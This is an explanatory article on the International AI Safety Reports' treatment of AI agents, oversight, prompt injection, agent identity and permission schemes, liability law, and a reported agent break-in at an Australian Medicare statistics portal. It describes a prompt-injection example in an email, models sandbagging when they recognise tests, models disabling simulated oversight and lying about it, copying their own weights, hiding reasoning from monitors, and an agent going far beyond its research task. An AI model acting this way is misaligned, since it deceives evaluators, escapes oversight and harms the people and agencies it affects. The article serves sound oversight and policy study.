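# AI agents, human oversight and risk management in the International AI Safety Reports

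## What the January 2025 report said about AI agents

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how to manage them. Governments agreed to support the review in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila. Seventy-five experts produced an interim edition in May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the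 United Nations. The experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. They aimed to give governments a common account of the science, including the points on which they disagree, and did not recommend policies.

By late 2024, companies were investing heavily in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In the January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues expected agents to bring "new, significant challenges for risk management". They expected this because developers build agents to need less human involvement, and that involvement had been the everyday check on what AI systems produced.

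### The terms

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. The language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example, but the definition also includes AlphaFold-3, which performs many different tasks within structural biology. The definition is less demanding than that of "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a possible future AI that equals humans at nearly all mental work.

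An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans, takes many steps and acts on its environment towards a goal, with little or no human oversight. It might create files, fill in forms on websites or hand part of the job to another agent. Developers often build agents by adding a thin layer of software, called scaffolding, to a language model. The scaffolding passes the model's output on as commands, for instance to a web browser, and feeds the results back into the model, which then produces the next command. The same model can therefore be used in both a chatbot and an agent.

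Risk management means identifying and assessing risks, then reducing and monitoring them. Human oversight is harder to define because Bengio and colleagues' glossary has no entry for it. The nearest entries are "control", which covers overseeing a system and adjusting or stopping it when it misbehaves, and "human in the loop", a requirement that a person approve an otherwise automated action in a critical area. Consistent with both, human oversight can be defined as people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it and step in before harm is done. Reading a log of an agent's actions the next morning does not meet this definition, because it is too late to step in.

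### Less oversight by design

In their chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues list six technical features of general-purpose AI that make its risks hard to manage, and agents come first. Their argument starts with chatbots. When someone asks a chatbot for computer code, a person then runs the code, debugs it and fits it into a larger program. The code does nothing until that person acts, so ordinary use includes a human check that nobody needs to plan.

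An agent given the same job writes the code, runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and runs it again. Customers want this because work is faster and cheaper when it doesn't wait for a person at every step. Better engineering will not restore human oversight of each step, because its absence is a large part of what customers pay for. This has several consequences, some better supported by evidence than others.

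Bengio and colleagues say that delegating to agents can raise the risk of accidents. When an agent makes a mistake, it has already acted, and its next actions may build on the error, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a piece of text that somebody may notice. General-purpose systems at the time made many mistakes, including invented legal precedents, faulty code and wrong medical information. The direct evidence that agents make accidents more likely is thin. The report cites one 2024 study, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, on escalation risks from language models in military and diplomatic decision-making, which is very different from editing software or booking a flight. The claim is a sensible inference and probably right, but few people had measured the effect.

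The evidence for hijacking is firmer. Hijacking, also known as prompt injection, means steering an agent by placing instructions in material it will read while working. Agents are vulnerable because language models receive both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to go through her inbox and draft replies. An attacker has sent her an email with a line telling any AI assistant to forward her last ten messages to an outside address. When the agent opens the email, that line enters the model's input alongside her request, and the model may produce a command to forward the messages. The attacker would then have them without needing her password. A chatbot without tools could read the same line, but at worst it would write something odd, because it cannot send email.

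Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described attacks of this kind on real applications in 2023. Bengio and colleagues draw on that work and add that agents on long tasks can be particularly vulnerable to manipulation. That makes sense, since a longer task usually involves more outside material, which gives attackers more chances to tamper with it.

Malicious users can use agents to automate parts of scams, hacking and weapons development without needing to hijack them. The report cites a 2024 study of AI agents that carry out common telephone scams by voice. Such scams otherwise need a human caller for every victim, so automation allows them to run at a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues also report that a chat system that refuses harmful requests in conversation can still behave harmfully when someone operates it as an agent, which means that safety training on conversations did not reliably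 carry over to actions.

In the executive summary, the experts raise two more concerns. The first is that users might not always know what their own agents are doing. An agent can work through dozens of websites and commands, and pass parts of the job to other agents, while the user sees only the request and the result. The second is that interactions between AI systems could create complex new risks. The summary gives no example, but one would be a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling faster than any person can follow, when each behaved well in tests alone but neither developer has tested them together.

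### Agents and loss of control

The most disputed consequence is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a hypothetical future scenario and say that agents could contribute to it if their capabilities advance significantly. They distinguish a passive form from an active one.

In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise, or they stop supervising because they trust the results. Research on "automation bias" documents many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. Competition also encourages delegation, since companies that delegate more may get ahead. The argument about agents supports this form most directly, because it requires only that people supervise the AI less and less, not that the AI be hostile. Researchers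 had nonetheless studied it very little.

Active loss of control, in which an AI system's own behaviour undermines human control, has had most of the attention. It requires both capabilities that would let the system escape control and something that leads the system to use them that way. Agents are relevant to the first condition because the list of ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant begins with autonomous action, planning and delegation. The list also includes deception, persuasion and offensive hacking.

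The second condition could arise because someone instructs a system to resist interference, or because the system is misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its capabilities against the intentions of its developers and users. One argument for expecting misaligned systems to resist interference is that most goals are harder to reach reliably while an overseer can interrupt. A system that had learned the wrong goal in training would then have an incentive to avoid interruption, whatever the goal was. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues point out a serious weakness in some of the main ones, which assume for simplicity that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. Real training does not work like that, so these models show that the problem is possible but not how probable it is.

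### Why testing might not be enough

The January 2025 report described weaknesses in testing AI systems before deployment, an obvious safeguard for agents that will work unsupervised. Evaluators relied mainly on spot checks in conditions that differ from real use, and users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. Bengio and colleagues also report a more basic objection from some researchers, who argue that testing could not assure the safety of an advanced agent if it can make long-term plans and tell a test from real use.

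For this they cite *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article in *Science* from April 2024, in which Cohen, Kolt and colleagues discuss what they call long-term planning agents. Its five authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the January 2025 report.

The argument is roughly that developers can learn about a system's later behaviour from a test only if the system behaves the same way in use. An agent may have acquired a long-term goal that its developers did not intend. The developers will release it if it behaves well during the test, but if it misbehaves they will retrain it or hold it back, and it will not achieve that goal. If such an agent plans far enough ahead and can tell that it is being tested, it will therefore behave well during the test, as will an agent with exactly the goals its developers wanted. A pass is then about equally likely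 whether the agent is safe or unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are about the same after a pass as before.

Bengio and colleagues also give the everyday example of a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is home.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that the resources needed to build them should be under stringent controls. The January 2025 report includes their argument about testing but leaves out the proposed ban, in keeping with its rule against recommending policies. A March 2025 position paper, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, calls the case for never developing such agents compelling. It adds that advanced agents may keep learning while in use, which blurs the line between training and use.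 If so, a system tested before release would change afterwards.

The argument is valid, but it depends on conditions that the agents of 2024 did not obviously meet. They struggled with long tasks, let alone long-term strategy. Researchers had studied deceptive good behaviour mainly in artificial set-ups, and Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence gave little indication of how likely it was in practice. So the argument gives no reason to discard tests of weaker agents. But it is hard to know when an agent is no longer weak, because developers mostly find that out by testing, and an agent that can behave well for a test could presumably also perform badly in one on purpose.

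### What agents could do in 2024

These concerns mattered more because agents were improving. The main evidence of improvement came from SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the project's code and a description of a problem, such as a bug. It has to find the cause and change the code, and its score is the share of problems it resolves. The best score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by the interim edition in May 2024 and 42% by the end of 2024. The 19 leading entries all dated from after May. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues give a rise from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024, but those scores are for a higher-quality subset of the problems and are not directly comparable with the others.

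A broader evaluation covered 77 tasks, from exploiting simple weaknesses in websites to training machine-learning models. The leading models, with scaffolding, succeeded at nearly 40% of them, about the same rate as people who had 30 minutes for each task. o1 made some progress on two of seven difficult tasks that imitated AI research, but completed neither.

The experts also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines neural networks with advanced planning techniques. It performed at silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof showed that planning methods were getting stronger, but it is a slightly odd example to use as evidence about agents. Proving a theorem doesn't involve using websites or handling other people's data, and it carries no risk of deleting files by mistake.

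Agents remained unreliable on tasks with many steps, which may be because small error rates compound. In a hypothetical case where errors at different steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent would look nearly perfect to someone watching one step at a time, but its chance of completing 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls below one half at the 69th step.

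If a person reviews every step and catches nine in ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1% to 0.1% per step. By the same calculation, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Removing the reviewer loses that gain unless the agent has become more reliable.

Real systems can do worse or better than the illustration suggests. Two studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found that error rates on reasoning problems grew faster with the number of steps than they would if the error rate per step were constant, so the simple formula underestimated errors on those problems. But an agent that runs its code and gets an error message can sometimes fix the mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. Most agents in late 2024 were not yet reliable enough for widespread use, which limited the harm they could do but made it riskier to leave them unsupervised with anything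 important.

### How far the experts went

Bengio and colleagues report broad consensus among experts that the AI of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but no such agreement about the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. If progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within several years; otherwise it was unlikely to. The newest evidence suggested small steps towards those capabilities. In tests that OpenAI commissioned before releasing o1, an outside organisation judged that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading oversight.

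Methods for managing the risks of agents were only beginning to be developed, and the most obvious one, having a person approve each action, reduces the autonomy that makes agents useful. That person provides direct oversight and can override the system, but is expensive, may be too slow or know too little about the subject, and is prone to the same automation bias that makes passive loss of control plausible. Bengio and colleagues suggest mixing human and automated monitoring where constant approval is impractical. They also describe limiting what an agent can reach, for example by running it in a separate computing environment instead of on the user's own machine. This is sound practice for an agent that writes and runs code, but it helps less when the agent's job is to act in the outside world. In those cases, even people sometimes find it hard to tell in advance which action will do harm.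 Tracing the harm to someone who is legally responsible for it is a separate problem.

After the report's cut-off for evidence but before its publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them at the front. o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. No information was public yet about how o3 would do at open-ended work in the real world. Bengio wrote that the results might matter for risks including loss of control, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing. o3's improvements included its results on SWE-bench, so the main text's account of what agents could do was already out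 of date when it was published.

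## Who answers for what an agent does

The January 2025 report discusses legal responsibility in part D of section 3.2.2, on the social obstacles to managing AI risk. Bengio and colleagues start from the principle that people and companies, not the technology, are responsible for harm, which is why developers keep a human in the loop in many critical areas. But it is hard to trace harm back to the people responsible, or to gather evidence that they were negligent, because even a model's developers struggle to explain why it produced a given output, and companies often keep their training data, methods and internal procedures confidential. Agents make this harder because, with less human oversight of each step, there may be no instruction or decision that led directly to the harmful act.

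The passage treats three questions as one: which system acted, on whose authority it acted, and who should pay or be punished. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to delete outdated customer files, and the agent also deletes a supplier's files from a drive that the two companies share. The drive's log may show only that someone used the manager's account. Even if the supplier finds out that an agent did it, it still doesn't know whether the manager had allowed the agent into that folder. Once both facts are known, the supplier could have a claim against the manager's employer, the agent's developer or both. Better records can help identify the system and the authority behind it, but who should pay or be punished is a legal question.

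### Tracing an act to an agent and a person

The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a short November 2025 report on safeguards and risk management, describes technical proposals for verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for single instances of a system, and explicit user permissions with logs that an auditor can check. It cites one work for each proposal, though the three works overlap.

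*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to online services. It points out that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. As a remedy, it proposes an "on-behalf-of" credential with separate identifiers for the person who delegated the task and the agent. A gateway checks the credential before letting the request through and records both identifiers. In the example of the shared drive, the log would show that an agent deleted the files under the manager's authority.

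This works well inside one organisation, where a single login system issues and checks every credential. According to South, existing standards are inadequate when an agent works across several organisations, keeps working long after the user has left, or passes tasks to other agents. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking, as a person would, bypass most of these controls. Many organisations lack such controls even internally. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A log entry made with a shared key may identify neither the agent nor the person.

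When thousands of copies of an agent product run at once, a separate identity for each product is not enough. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up the history of a particular plane. The ID would link to the system's documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

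Those last links matter when agents delegate. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make them. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and, through the companies' logs, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

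An ID is useful evidence only if nobody has faked it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures offer some protection, but people who run agents on their own machines may attach no ID at all. Chan and colleagues warn against using IDs as the sole evidence in an investigation, because a false match could lead to accusations against someone who lacks the means to contest them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

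Identifying the agent instance and its user does not show what the user allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording this permission with three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which authorises the agent to act within stated limits. This third token refers to the other two, so a service can check that all three belong together. It can also include an expiry date, a way to revoke it and an address for logs.

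Setting the limits is harder than signing them. People prefer writing "clear out the old customer files" to filling in a table of access rights, but a language model may misread a plain-language limit, or an attacker's text may override it. South and colleagues therefore suggest having a model translate the instruction into exact rules, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. The rules mostly cover which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, because those are easier to list than everything the agent might do with them. A rule limiting the agent to the manager's own folders would have stopped it from deleting the supplier's files. If she had approved a rule covering the whole drive, the log would record her approval, but not whether she had read the rule. South and colleagues note that people who are frequently asked for permission start granting it without proper review.

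None of these records shows why an agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues stress that a credential establishes who is connected to a service, not what they will do next, so an agent with flawless credentials can still exceed its mandate. If a line hidden in one of the customer files had hijacked the agent, the log of the deletion would look the same as if the agent had made a mistake. To tell the two apart, an investigator would also need a record of everything the agent had read.

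Long chains of delegation remain a weak point. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain verify the authority of the person at the start of the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on wider permissions than it received. These methods cannot correct a permission that was too wide to begin with, and in some designs a model chooses that permission.

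The Key Update describes these frameworks as being at an early stage, and lists cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as problems to solve for real use. In a nearby passage on techniques for tracking AI models, it also warns that overly broad monitoring could enable surveillance of legitimate research or user activity. This privacy objection seems at least as strong for agents, because a full log of what someone's agent does is largely a log of that person's affairs. South and colleagues acknowledge that a login provider which checks every token could follow a person's agents from one service to another, and they suggest credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. Chan and colleagues would limit any ID requirement to settings where agents can do serious harm, such as large financial transactions or contact with people. That seems a reasonable compromise,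 but many smaller harms would stay hard to trace.

### Who pays under the law

Otsuka and colleagues also write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. This is fair if they mean rules designed for agents, but general law already applies to the companies behind them. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

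California has since written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as "narrow but targeted".

The rule prevents a company from shifting the blame onto its agent, but it does not make anyone liable automatically. The injured party still has to prove a case, typically under the general rule, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was not foreseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The foreseeability argument may partly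 restore the forbidden defence, because a company that cannot plead that its agent acted by itself can still plead that no careful company would have expected the agent to do what it did. The section also gives no formula for dividing the blame between a developer, a business that adapted the agent and a user, and it does not require any of them to keep logs.

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm with its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Council of the European Union corrected it in its *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), earlier products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new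 ones. This exception could matter a great deal for agents because developers update them often.

The Directive counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Several provisions bear directly on agents:

- **Evidence.** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the developer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.
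- **Changes after release.** Courts must take into account a product's ability to go on learning. A developer remains liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the product is within its control.
- **Hijacking.** An outsider's part in causing the damage does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. If an agent is defective because it is too easy to hijack, the developer cannot escape by blaming the attacker.
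- **Foreign developers.** When a developer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative.

The evidence rules address fairly directly the opacity that Bengio and colleagues described. But the Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose agent wipes its photographs could claim, but the supplier with the deleted files could not, nor could someone whose agent spent money on the wrong flights. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which may be a tempting defence when even developers understand their models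 poorly. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to work out what people are entitled to expect of an agent.

The Product Liability Directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not at people who use an agent carelessly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against careless users therefore depend on the law of each member state, as do claims for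 losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another government body, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

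Only OpenAI could identify which system had acted, and it took weeks to do so. Its security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The published timeline contains no sign that the agency had noticed anything before then. An ID attached to the agent's requests could have pointed the agency to OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had put IDs on its internal agents and the agency had noticed the intrusion.

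The question of authority looks simpler, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and no outside customer appears in the account. The agent's reported task was research, and the agency had opened the portal to the public only for published statistics. A permission log would therefore show a legitimate task and an act well outside it. Permissions might not have prevented the breach, however. A list of approved websites for research on Australian medical spending might well have included the Medicare statistics portal, so the rules would have had to limit what the agent did on the site.

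If the agency sued for compensation in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still contest whether it had failed to take ordinary care, whether anyone could have foreseen the break-in, and how much of the fault lay with the agency for leaving a weakness in its portal. The missing safeguards would presumably make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The EU's new Directive would not help the agency even if the breach had happened in Europe, because the breach came months too early, the victim was a public agency, and unauthorised access to files is not among the types of damage the Directive covers. Criminal punishment would be even harder to secure, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended or knew of the unauthorised access, and nothing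 in the published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI did at the time.

Much of the anger in Australia was about the delay. The government made the breach public in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious that the company had taken months to disclose the breach. The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. But OpenAI caused most of the delay, including about four weeks between documenting the breach and sending the email. Neither AB 316 nor the EU Directive requires a company to tell a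 victim what its agent has done, and a victim who doesn't know about a breach cannot ask for logs or go to court. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for it.

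## How the Key Updates and the 2026 report revised the picture

Two short Key Updates revised the January 2025 report before the second full edition was published on 3 February 2026. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards. Between the two full editions, agents got much better at programming. Researchers also gathered evidence that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, a problem that had been mostly theoretical in January 2025.

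### High scores and unfinished office work

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the results for SWE-bench, the test built from real software problems. The best models solved over 60% of the problems in its higher-quality subset, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025, up from about 40% in late 2024. These numbers come from the research group Epoch AI. The January report gave a slightly higher figure for 2024, presumably because its source ran the test differently.

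Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and from letting models work through more intermediate steps before answering. Rewarding correct answers is easiest where software can check them, as in mathematics and programming, so it makes sense that models improved most there.

Some of the rise may be due to memorisation. One analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks, which suggests that the problems were in the models' training data. On a programming test built to avoid this, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium tasks and none of the hard ones.

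Agents did much worse at ordinary office work. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in customer service simulations, which domain experts judged realistic in 90% of cases. In a simulated software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails. At open-ended jobs on the web, such as planning a trip or buying something, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. Bengio and colleagues attributed the poor office results partly to AI systems not learning on the job as a human colleague would. A manager who judged an agent by its programming score could easily supervise its office work too little.

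### What a time horizon measures

A SWE-bench score gives the share of problems an agent solves, but not how hard a task it can manage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures that with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only estimates. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

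p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The best 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article that accompanied the first Key Update. The Key Update reports a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours because it counts from an earlier date.

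A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is a problem for users, who may not know beforehand which kind of task they are handing over.

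The measure also covers a narrow range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so its time estimates are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone familiar with the code would need. Most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A time horizon also doesn't measure damage, because a failed task counts the same whether the agent stopped harmlessly or deleted the project's files.

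### When a model recognises a test

The first Key Update describes a few studies in which models identified that they were in a test and produced outputs that misled the evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. Most of the evidence came from laboratory settings, and other research found that models were not yet good enough at this to cause harm in real use.

The finding was firmer four months later, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second full edition that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when the experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The claim is only about what models produce, not whether they are conscious.

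Cohen and colleagues' argument about the limits of testing applies to agents that can both plan far ahead and tell a test from real use. By early 2026, leading models could often tell when they were being tested, but they were still poor at long-term planning.

Test results become less informative even if models recognise only some of the tests. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then catches 45% of them, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous rises to about 6%. Evaluators see a pass in both cases and may not know which figure applies.

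Bengio and colleagues report that early attempts to train models not to do this reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, and that penalising it can teach a model to produce outputs that get past the monitoring. An evaluator who no longer sees the behaviour therefore cannot be sure that it has stopped.

### Asking the user first

If tests before release give less assurance, it matters more that people monitor agents as they work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in the second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that monitoring gets harder as agents become more capable, because agents act fast and in complex settings. Some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

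Approving every action would be very slow. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task that an expert could do alone in two hours. If the user spends 30 seconds reviewing each action, the review takes 100 minutes. With another 30 minutes for the agent's own work, the job takes 130 minutes, which is longer than the expert would need. Spending five seconds per action would cut the review to about 17 minutes, but few people can judge a change to a large program that quickly.

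Confirming a single plan at the start takes much less time and is probably good enough for many jobs, but the user approves the plan before the agent has read the web pages and files that may change what it does. A plan to compare fares and book the cheapest flight looks the same whether or not one of the travel sites contains an attacker's instructions. A developer could also have the agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. If ten of the 200 actions were hard to undo, reviewing them would take five minutes, but somebody would have to work out in advance which actions belonged on the list.

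AI developers reported falling success rates for prompt injection against models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but in late 2025 attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%, and an attacker with 100 tries would fail about once in a thousand. Real tries are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once may well resist it again, and an attacker can learn from failure. But someone who plants instructions across many web pages gets extra tries with little effort.

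Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" here for inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, which is broader than hijacking. The figure therefore does not measure exactly how often a hostile web page would take over an agent.

Developers respond by layering safeguards, so that one may stop what another misses. They can filter a model's inputs and outputs and monitor its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. These layers prevent many harms, but researchers have built attacks that break several layers in turn. A model trained with feedback on its chain of thought may also stop writing down the suspicious steps while still producing the bad result.

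### What the 2026 report changed and kept

Early in the second edition, Bengio and colleagues say that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago". This is shorter than the two-hour figure because it is the time horizon at 80% success, while the horizon of just over two hours is at 50%.

Elsewhere, the report gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Putting that figure and GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes into the formula above gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% success and about 30 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is a crude extrapolation, since METR says that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, an agent that can complete two-hour tasks half the time may be reliable enough to work unsupervised only on very short ones. Bengio and colleagues think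 that even 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professions.

On reliability, the experts kept their main point from January 2025, that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in. AI systems generally made fewer mistakes than a year earlier, and companies had deployed far more agents. Agents still lost track of their progress on long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole job. In one failure the report describes, an agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. According to Bengio and colleagues, no combination of existing methods achieves the reliability that critical uses require.

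The Key Updates and the 2026 report also say more about groups of agents than the January 2025 report did. In a system for reviewing research literature, for example, a lead agent may split up the question and give each part to another agent. An early mistake can then spread through the rest of the work. Agents built on the same model may also fail in the same way at the same time, which would make having one agent check another less useful than it seems. Evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited.

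The treatment of loss of control changed more. The 2026 report considers whether a system has the capabilities to undermine human control and whether something leads it to use them, but it also adds the deployment environment, meaning how critical the systems around the AI are, what it can access and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could in principle set up copies of itself, whereas a customer service chatbot without that access could not. The addition is useful because companies can limit access and permissions now, without first determining a model's goals. Competition gives them a reason not to, since limits can be costly and slow to build.

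The laboratory evidence had also grown. In one study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one experiment, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. But the researchers had arranged these situations, and models in other tests could not reliably complete the steps needed for real self-copying, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues therefore still judged that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. They again report wide disagreement among experts about what comes next. They give less space than before to passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over control, and discuss part of it under risks to human autonomy.

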